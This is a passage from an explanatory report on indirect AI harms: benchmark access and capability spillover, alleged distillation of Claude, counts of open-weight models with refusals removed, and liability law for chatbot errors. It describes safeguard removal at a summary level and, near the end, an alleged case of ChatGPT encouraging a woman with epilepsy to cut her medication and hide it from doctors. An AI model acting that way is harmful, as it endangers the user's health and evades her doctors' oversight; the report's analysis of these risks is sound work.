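A developer gains more real ability from a benchmark by using it to choose between designs than by training on the answers, which is the most obvious misuse but mostly produces a misleading score. If a lab trains 20 small models with slightly different methods, tests them all and applies the best method to its next large model, it can improve without training on any of the benchmark's problems. One commenter distinguished testing a finished model, which measures the developer's progress, from testing many small models and half-trained versions,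 which helps the developer make more progress.

A developer needs frequent access to a benchmark to use it to improve its models. If Epoch had kept FrontierMath to itself and tested only finished models, OpenAI would have learned much less from it. The written solutions could also help, because a developer can use them to check each step of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

However, a very hard test is a poor guide at first. Two small models that can solve 2% and 3% of such problems would average six and nine correct answers out of 300, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. FrontierMath would have become a better guide as models began to solve a quarter or half of its problems, which was also when it became most informative to the public.

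Some people in the discussion still thought the benchmark was worth building. One argued that the benefit of warning the world about AI's progress probably outweighed the harm of accelerating it. Another replied that contributors who had hoped to provide that warning had instead given a leading developer a score to improve. Both could be right, and the complaint would hold even if the benchmark had not accelerated progress at all, because Epoch had denied the contributors a choice.

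OpenAI also commissioned a harder set of problems, which it would own as well. One commenter warned that the company might break its promise not to train on these problems, which could speed up its progress further.

The jump from about 2% to about 25% doesn't show how much OpenAI's access helped, because o3 may have been better at mathematics than earlier models. It would be more informative to compare the FrontierMath scores of OpenAI's models with those of other companies' models that score about the same on other hard mathematics tests. But this comparison would mainly detect an advantage specific to the benchmark, because if OpenAI had used FrontierMath to find better training methods, its models would have improved on the other tests as well.

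### Measuring spillover from a method

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that researchers measure how much a method improves both its safety goal, such as resistance to attack, and general performance, such as accuracy on a standard test. They call the second effect a capabilities externality and want safety researchers to keep it small. If two methods make a model equally resistant to attack but only one also makes it more intelligent, they regard the method that doesn't as the clearer gain for safety, because greater intelligence can help or harm.

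They also wrote a questionnaire. One question is how the work could speed up general capabilities or the onset of catastrophic risk. Others are whether it makes progress on tasks that capability researchers already study, whether it helps with goals such as planning, efficiency or following clear instructions, and whether it improves safety only as a by-product of making AI more capable.

RLHF does badly on this questionnaire because following clear instructions is close to what InstructGPT was trained to do. Hendrycks and Mazeika used human feedback as an example of spillover months before ChatGPT came out. They reasoned that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on users' preferences about everyday tasks tends to make it more generally intelligent.

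Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the dangers of such models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of safety problems are already open, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field improve capabilities and then study the results. This is good advice for most projects, but it's a less convincing answer to Christiano, who argued that the field was neglecting human-feedback training.

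The questionnaire's main weakness is that researchers fill it in themselves. The example answers present an anomaly-detection paper as "our work" and as improving the balance between safety and capabilities. That may well be correct, but few applicants would conclude the opposite about their own proposal. The questionnaire also has no question about what would happen without the project, so the answers can show that a method makes AI more capable but not that it makes those capabilities arrive sooner.

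### Safety scores that rise with capability

A related problem is that a safety score may improve just because models are getting better overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the test scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted average on which the models differed most. This average captured about 71% of the variation in the results, and they used it as each model's capability score.

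Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%, on a scale where 100% means identical rankings and −100% means opposite ones. Capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark in that range is hard to tell apart from another capability test. They treated anything below 40% as low.

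| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Questions for research on supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
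| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tested largely tracked capability. The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse on safety. The last figure is negative almost by definition, because that benchmark rewards ignorance of biology. The correlation for sycophancy was nearly the same (−65.6%) in base models, which hadn't been through chat training, so it may not be due to RLHF, even though raters might be expected to reward flattery.

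Whether a safety measure tracks capabilities can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a simple right-or-wrong version, the score equals the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). A model that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims certainty is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.10. Across language models, Brier results had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that used only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

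### What the correlations leave open

A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score better on a safety test, not that raising the safety score makes a model more capable. Older children are taller and read better than younger ones, but practising reading doesn't make a child taller. Ren and colleagues' method therefore helps to show whether a safety score would have risen anyway, but measuring the spillover from a particular project takes an experiment. The project's team would apply its method to one copy of a starting model, use the same amount of computing power for ordinary training on another copy, and compare the two.

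The 40% threshold is also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. Eight of the 26 models belonged to one family, Qwen 1.5, so they were hardly independent. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating as training methods change, so a reviewer in 2026 should ask for new figures rather than rely on the table.

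A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, either, since a test with random scores would have a correlation near zero. The study also left out several areas without established benchmarks, including research on how models work internally.

Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should move away from problems that larger models will solve by themselves. That makes sense if the solution will arrive before anyone gets hurt. But if a hospital is already using a model that gives false answers, the next model's better score won't help current patients, so an early fix may be worth funding even if a later model would have brought it anyway.

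### Questions for a reviewer

Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. A reviewer can make this harder by asking for evidence that an outsider could check:

- **Would the safety measure improve anyway?** The applicants should report its correlation with general capability across recent models, and explain why the problem can't wait if the correlation is high.
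- **What else does the method improve?** Exam-style tests aren't enough. InstructGPT's small model could have looked unremarkable on a test of knowledge and still have been much more useful, so the comparison should include users' preferences and the cost of reaching the same performance.
- **Would a product team pay for this?** If so, the work may well happen without the grant, but it's also more likely to speed up AI if the grant brings it forward.
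- **What will safety researchers do with the extra time?** An early start has little value if the follow-up work needs models that don't exist yet. The proposal should name the follow-up experiments and the size of model they need.
- **Who can see a benchmark's problems and solutions, and how often can they run it?** A written agreement should cover choosing between designs as well as training. The benchmark's builder should keep a holdout set large enough to detect a suspicious difference, and have it ready before any sponsor announces a score.
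- **What will contributors know before they agree to help?** They should know who is paying and who will have access. If a contract forbids telling them, the reviewer can make the grant conditional on changing it.
- **Which result would the team hold back?** It's easier to agree on this before the experiment than after a striking success, when the researchers have a paper to publish and their employer may have a product to launch.

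## Distillation and open weights: deployed models that others turn into less safe ones

A company that sells access to a model to millions of customers, or publishes the model itself, has much less control over what others do with it than a benchmark builder, who can negotiate a contract with the one company that sees the benchmark's problems. Some people use the model to build systems with weaker safeguards than the original. Harm from those systems is third-order because it comes from other developers adapting a deployed model, and it can occur even if the original model never hurt anyone.

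A developer can use a deployed model to make a less safe one through distillation, which means training another model on the deployed model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Collecting outputs is unnecessary with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights), run them and modify them.

### The campaigns alleged in February 2026

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Answers that show their reasoning are especially useful because the second model can learn the steps as well as the conclusion. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, as the reward model does in human-feedback training. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

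In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories had got access through resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts.

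Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of the Moonshot data matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of the MiniMax traffic matched that company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so this is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

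OpenAI had made a similar accusation 11 days earlier in a memo to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The News quotes OpenAI's claims that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically. In testimony that April, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, also named Google and xAI as accusers.

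DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the memo. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers had told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that their R1 model hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its training data from the web might have included some AI-generated text. That answer doesn't address the later campaigns.

Even if the attribution is right, the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the laboratories gained. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in 2025 to distil R1 into smaller models. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 16 times that number, and DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are less than a fifth of it. Either amount could plausibly improve a model. But Anthropic also claimed that the laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Testing that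 claim would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers.

Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards is also plausible but unproven. It published no tests of how the distilled models handled dangerous requests. Claude's answers to coding questions would contain few refusals, so a model trained on them would have little chance to learn when to refuse. ASIS International reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios also warned of foreign actors deliberately stripping out safeguards. However, the laboratory that distills the model could add its own safety training. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to write replies that avoided politically sensitive subjects, so DeepSeek can presumably train a model to follow restrictions when it wants to.

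Anthropic competes with these laboratories and used the allegations to argue for limits on chip exports to China, but neither fact makes the allegations false. Lichtenberg (2026) places the dispute within a longer debate about what separates fraud from standard industry practice. American developers have also trained on material whose owners objected, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors over pirated books. Using fake accounts would still be deceptive, regardless of what Anthropic did with the books.

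### How many modified models are in circulation

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can undo that training, and the developer can't see it happen. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), this used to require an expert, but now an amateur with a cheap laptop can do it. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models altered in one particular way, up from about 600 in 2024.

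In a broader count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had intentionally removed the safeguards. The count covers January 2024 to early March 2026. People published about 89 of these models a month until software that made removing safeguards easier appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Roughly 44% of the total therefore dates from the last four and a half months of that period.

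The team also found 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original, which run on ordinary computers. Deleting an original leaves its copies in place. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, so action against a few large copiers would affect many models. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says these models persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many, so the effect of the removal is unclear.

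Earlier studies found numbers of the same order. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 modified repositories (the pages where people publish models) and found that the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads. 10a Labs reports that the models in that study complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified about 11,000 of 17,104 candidates as modified.

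The totals depend on the search terms and on what counts as a separate model. 10a Labs counted repositories, some of which may hold the same weights. It classified them with a language model and didn't check a sample by hand. It couldn't count private copies. Modified models make up well under 1% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face.

On GitHub, a code-sharing site, the team found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a modified model. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The others could have had lawful or harmful uses. These figures don't show how many people used the applications or who was harmed.

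### Benefits and marginal risk

Open weights let researchers study a model's internal workings, and let a hospital run the model without sending patient records to an outside company. They also reduce dependence on a single vendor, which is one of the harms on the colonoscopy map. Models without refusals also have lawful uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. The developer of a popular modification tool argued that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would keep their power permanently.

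*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm that open release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If 100 fraudsters write their messages with a modified open model, and 90 could have got equally good messages from a closed chatbot, the release made a difference only to the other ten. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse hadn't made this comparison. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration likewise found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring them.

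Both assessments are now more than two years old, and models have improved a lot since then. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to Michigan Public's account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some closed models can already find and exploit software flaws. If the gap stays the same, people will be able to download models with similar abilities within a year, and defenders have until then to fix what flaws they can.

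A closed model's developer can ban a user or correct a mistake, but nobody can recall open weights once others have copied them. Developers can reduce some of the danger before release. Early research suggests that removing material on biological weapons from the training data makes a model less likely to give harmful answers, but this can also remove knowledge that may be useful in medicine.

### When the culprit can't pay

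Suppose a foundation pays a developer to build and publish an open-weight model for a language that commercial chatbots handle badly. An application developer adapts it into an assistant for bank customers and publishes that version too. A stranger removes the assistant's refusals and uses it to run a scam, which costs a retired teacher $20,000. The scammer is plainly liable, but nobody can find him, so she considers suing the foundation and the two developers in an American court.

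The scammer's crime is an intervening cause, which usually defeats a negligence claim unless the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a building manager who leaves the master keys in the lobby can't escape liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar. Thousands of modified models are already public, so a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected another one.

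But those thousands of models also weaken her case. If the scammer could have downloaded a comparable model from somebody else, she can't show that she would have kept her money without this release. Her case is stronger if this was the only model that wrote her language fluently. She would also find it hard to establish a duty of care, because her loss is purely financial.

A developer whose model somebody distilled has a stronger defence, because the other laboratory took its answers by deception. Its position is roughly that of a driver whose car is stolen by a thief who then injures a pedestrian. Courts have generally refused to hold the driver liable, though some have allowed claims where the driver left the keys in the ignition and theft was likely. Someone harmed by the second model would have to prove that the original developer's security was careless and that the stolen answers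 gave the second model the ability used to harm her. It's hard to see how she could trace one scam message to particular exchanges among 13 million.

### Suppliers of parts and dangerous things

American product liability law has a separate rule for companies that supply components. A supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective. Under this rule, a company that only sells sound steel isn't liable for a badly designed bridge.

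The teacher could argue that safeguards an amateur can remove are defective. The developer would reply that a stranger altered the model after release, which is often a good defence, and that a set of weights isn't a product. Neither argument is certain to succeed.

The closest test so far was *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had become attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app. In a 2025 order, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized his mother's allegations against Google. The app's founders had worked at Google on an earlier chatbot, which the company declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started Character Technologies, and Google later supplied it with cloud computing in return for a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares). The mother also alleged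 that the founders had first built the app's underlying model at Google.

The judge, who had to accept the mother's allegations as true at that stage, let the claims against Google proceed. The mother's lawyer told Law360 that it was historic for Google to face liability as a maker of component parts. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google had been a component supplier.

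Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, explains that the judge inferred from Google employees' early concerns in 2021 that Google might have known the Character AI app was defective. He adds that evidence of later safety improvements could have undone that inference.

Negligent entrustment covers someone who hands a dangerous thing to a person they have reason to know will misuse it, such as a car owner who gives the keys to a drunk friend. It normally concerns physical injury, so it wouldn't help the teacher. The supplier must also know something about the recipient, and a developer that offers a model for public download doesn't know who will take it. A developer that gives one customer special access after being warned about that customer is much closer to the car owner.

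Providing money can occasionally lead to liability for negligent entrustment. In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), Vermont's supreme court held that someone can be liable for funding a relative's car purchase if she knows the relative is unfit to drive. Few funders know that much about the people who will eventually use a grantee's model.

### Helping a wrongdoer, and merely knowing about one

Aiding and abetting makes a person liable for somebody else's wrong. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh et al* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court set out how much help is enough to create that liability. After the terrorist group ISIS attacked an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, killing 39 people, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and spread propaganda but did too little to remove it.

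The court's test requires that somebody committed a wrong, and that the defendant was generally aware of its own role and knowingly gave substantial help. Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so weak evidence of one calls for stronger evidence of the other. The companies knew that ISIS was among their users, but they treated it like anyone else and had no close connection with the attack. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies hadn't consciously and culpably taken part in the attack.

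In 2025 the US Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales that supplied drug cartels. The manufacturers knew that some dealers broke the law, but Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped bring about.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in a copyright case, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over about two years, the internet provider Cox received 163,148 notices about piracy on subscribers' connections. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. The justices unanimously ruled for Cox, and seven of them held that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent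 only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, or that it tailored the service to infringement, leaving no other substantial use.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox wasn't liable but objected to limiting the claim to those two forms. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, as when someone gives a gun to a person they know will shoot somebody. Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly abandoned a standard appeals courts had used for over 50 years. Under that standard, knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability.

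*Cox* doesn't govern the teacher's claim, because she isn't suing over copyright. *Taamneh* concerned a federal anti-terrorism law, and state courts can define aiding and abetting differently, although the decision drew on common-law principles that those courts also use. The two cases suggest that publishing a general-purpose model isn't aiding and abetting, even if the developer knows that some people will misuse it. The makers of the 411 malicious applications are far more exposed to liability, especially if they advertise the applications for fraud.

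A connection with one known business can also be enough for a claim to proceed. In *Garcia*, the judge refused to rule out Google's liability for aiding Character.AI's alleged misconduct (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). According to Goldman, she based this partly on the cloud services Google provided. Google was supplying one company whose product it allegedly knew was defective, whereas Twitter was open to everyone.

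| Doctrine | Model developer | Application developer | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening cause | Usually a good defence to a stranger's crime, but weaker if that crime was the obvious risk of release | Weaker if it supplied the culprit directly | Strongest, because the grantee's own decisions also come first |
| Component-supplier rule | Applies if the model was defective or the developer helped to build it into the harmful product | Applies if others build on its version; for its own finished product, it is the manufacturer | Doesn't apply to money alone |
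| Negligent entrustment | Possible with a customer it knows to be dangerous | Possible with a customer it knows to be dangerous | Very unlikely unless it knows the recipient is unfit |
| Aiding and abetting | Requires knowing, substantial help with a particular wrong | The same, with more risk if it promotes harmful uses | Requires support for the wrong itself, beyond support for the organisation |

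### Why funders are rarely liable

The foundation in the example is unlikely to be liable to the teacher. It didn't build the model or deal with the scammer, and the law generally doesn't require a funder to control what an independent grantee does. Even shareholders, who own part of a company, aren't ordinarily liable for its debts. To hold a shareholder liable under the Florida test that the *Garcia* court applied, a plaintiff must prove that the shareholder controlled the company so completely that it had no real independent existence, used it fraudulently or improperly, and caused the injury by doing so.

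A funder takes on more risk if it makes the grantee's decisions. If the foundation chose the training data and approved the release, the teacher could accuse the foundation itself of carelessness. Ordinary oversight involves much less control. For example, Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board let Open Philanthropy take part in the board's decisions, but with only one vote.

The conditions a foundation attaches to its funding can raise or lower its liability risk. Requiring an independent safety test before release probably lowers it. If the foundation performs the test itself, it may owe reasonable care to the people the test is supposed to protect, particularly if the developer drops its own checks because it is relying on the foundation's. The riskiest condition would be one that makes the harm more likely, such as withholding the final payment unless the developer publishes the weights by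 March, with or without the test results.

An indemnity can make a funder pay even if it did nothing wrong. If the foundation promised to cover the developer's legal losses and the teacher won $20,000 from the developer, the foundation would owe that sum under the contract. Grant agreements often contain the opposite promise, in which the grantee agrees to cover the funder's losses. But the grantee can pay only as much as its assets and insurance allow, so one with $500,000 in total can't cover a $5 million judgment.

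Asking no questions and setting no conditions would be a poor way for the foundation to avoid a small risk, though a cautious lawyer might advise it. The aiding-and-abetting cases suggest that mere knowledge seldom creates liability, and a foundation that deliberately stays ignorant would find it harder to justify having paid for the model.

### Duties of modifiers under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also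 assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties for such models. Otherwise, the duties cover only the modification. A laboratory that trains its own model on another model's answers is the provider of a new model if it offers that model in the EU.

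The threshold is far too high to apply to most people who remove safeguards. The smallest models that the guidelines normally cover took about 10²³ operations to train, so the threshold for modifying one is a third of that, or 3.3 × 10²². A laptop running at ten trillion operations a second completes 6 × 10¹⁵ in ten minutes, less than a five-millionth of the threshold. Computing power is a reasonable sign of how much work went into a modification, but a very small change can make a model much more dangerous.

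The application developer probably wouldn't have a model provider's duties either. It would still be the provider of the AI system it built, and its duties would depend on how people use that system. If it turned the bank assistant into a tool for deciding who gets a loan, the stricter rules for high-risk systems would apply. Those rules also apply to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary one a high-risk purpose.

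Funders aren't on the Act's list of regulated parties. But anyone who has a model developed and offers it under their own name, even for free, can be a provider. The foundation would take on a provider's duties if it commissioned the language model and published it under its own brand.

The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of this money goes to the developer of the original model. The EU's separate product liability rules exempt some open-source software.

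### Legal liability or moral exposure?

For now, contributing to a dangerous system that somebody else builds is mainly a moral and regulatory matter. But a developer can't dismiss the legal risk if it helps a particular wrongdoer, encourages harmful uses or works on the finished product. The people who remove the safeguards have the most direct legal responsibility, but many of them are anonymous or have no money. Porcaro advocates strict liability for the most dangerous models, but even then a victim would have to prove that the developer's model, rather than one of thousands of others, caused her loss.

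The foundation's moral responsibility depends on the same comparison. Speakers of the neglected language may benefit greatly from the model because commercial chatbots serve them badly. Scammers who don't speak it may benefit for the same reason, so the marginal risk could be higher than for another model in English. The foundation could ask the developer to test how well the model writes scam messages compared with existing tools, and to offer it first through a website where the developer can block abusers. If the model is much better at this than existing tools, the foundation can still change the release plan, which it can't do once the weights are public.

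## Air Canada, Google and OpenAI: liability for wrong answers

Someone harmed by a wrong answer from a company's own chatbot knows which company runs it and can usually produce the conversation, whereas the victim of a scammer who used a modified open-weight model may find nobody to sue. The harm from a wrong answer is first-order, and it resembles harm from careless human advice or a false newspaper story, for which the law already has remedies.

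Five disputes show how those remedies work when software writes the answer. An airline passenger in Canada and two publishers in Germany won their cases, and an American radio host lost his. Two suits against OpenAI from the autumn of 2026 are undecided, and their factual claims are still allegations.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline didn't accept applications after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

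The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The duty was easy to establish because Moffatt was a customer.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it didn't explain why. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. That was the tribunal's description of what the argument implied, though Schneier presents it as the airline's own argument. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

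The chatbot's answer had also linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. Air Canada's last defence relied on its contract terms, but the airline never produced them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Low (2024) wondered what the terms were and whether they would have held up against a consumer.

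Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The award seems to be C$10 too low. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36.)

The decision has had more influence on public discussion than its legal weight suggests. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, and Steve Hedley, another scholar on Low's mailing list, thought its analysis rather superficial. The tribunal found Air Canada careless without any evidence of how the airline had tested the chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development, because earlier law had concerned pre-programmed tools. Even that may overstate the change, because Air Canada's chatbot may also have been pre-programmed. The airline didn't disclose how it worked, and Moffatt used it about three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

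### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts radio programmes about gun rights. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. The real suit had nothing to do with him, and he sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

He got further than many expected. His brief to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County (2025) recounts that OpenAI tried three times to have the case dismissed before any evidence was available. The court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* rejected the third attempt in January 2024 without giving reasons. OpenAI won in May 2025 on summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because no important fact is in dispute.

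The judge held that the answer wasn't defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken it as fact. Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains that Riehl knew ChatGPT invented things, had seen repeated warnings about this, and was asking about a lawsuit too recent for the model to know. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

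The judge also found no proof of negligence, because Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was careless in itself, since OpenAI knew it would make mistakes. The judge replied that accepting this argument would amount to imposing strict liability.

Because Walters was a public figure, American law required him to prove not just negligence but "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) therefore began its account of the facts with his national fame. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters didn't challenge him. Walters also admitted suffering no actual loss.

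The case had so many weaknesses that it is a poor guide to stronger ones. Suppose an employer who had never seen ChatGPT invent anything had read the same accusation about a private citizen and withdrawn a job offer. That plaintiff would have a reader who believed the accusation, a real loss and no need to prove malice. Goldman also notes that judging OpenAI by industry practice is problematic because a company of its size largely sets that practice.

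### Google's AI summaries in Germany

Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches. In January 2026 someone searched for a Munich publishing group together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said the group was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the group to companies that trick people into subscriptions.

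None of the pages it cited made that connection. The first, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publishers. On 2 February the publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyer used its online form. Eight days later the search still produced similar text.

The group and one of its subsidiaries asked for an injunction, an order to stop, rather than compensation. German courts can grant an injunction without finding the defendant at fault. Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the request on 28 May, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation.

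Google argued that it had only run a search engine. Under German case law, a search engine has to act on a harmful page only after someone reports an obvious violation, because it can't check the whole web. The court refused to extend this protection to the overviews, which reworded and reorganised the material and contained claims found in none of the sources. The publishers couldn't sue the cited websites over statements those sites had never made, so protecting Google would have left the publishers without an effective remedy. Google could also have compared the overviews with their sources without contacting anybody.

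Google's lawyers added that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared users who read only the overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page, whom German press law protects when a headline makes sense by itself. It also said the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

By then the summaries no longer contained the false claims, but that didn't satisfy the court, because the same algorithms could produce them again. A company with a generative system has to stop it from writing the falsehood again, which is harder to guarantee than the removal of a false newspaper article.

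The publishers lost on two statements. They hadn't disproved the first, that they worked with a debt collector, and the second wasn't in either overview. Google told The Decoder that the feature is designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That is a weak answer to a claim found on none of the cited pages. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false* (2026) reports that the company said on 12 June it would appeal, so a higher court may rule differently.

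Other German courts have taken a similar approach. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) describes a September 2025 Hamburg injunction over an overview that invented harsh customer criticism of a company. That court also attributed the text to Google. It said Google wasn't liable for every error but had to act once the company showed specifically that the claim was untrue. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, a Frankfurt court accepted the same month that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

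The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because one of its AI Overviews falsely identified him as a sex offender. Canadian defamation law generally presumes that damaging words are false and harmful, so he may avoid several of the problems that defeated Walters's claim.

### The Wan family's suit over epilepsy medication

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy that medication kept under control. She died of complications of the disease in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. According to Sen's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication and hide the plan from her doctors, and that it dismissed symptoms that could have been warning signs.

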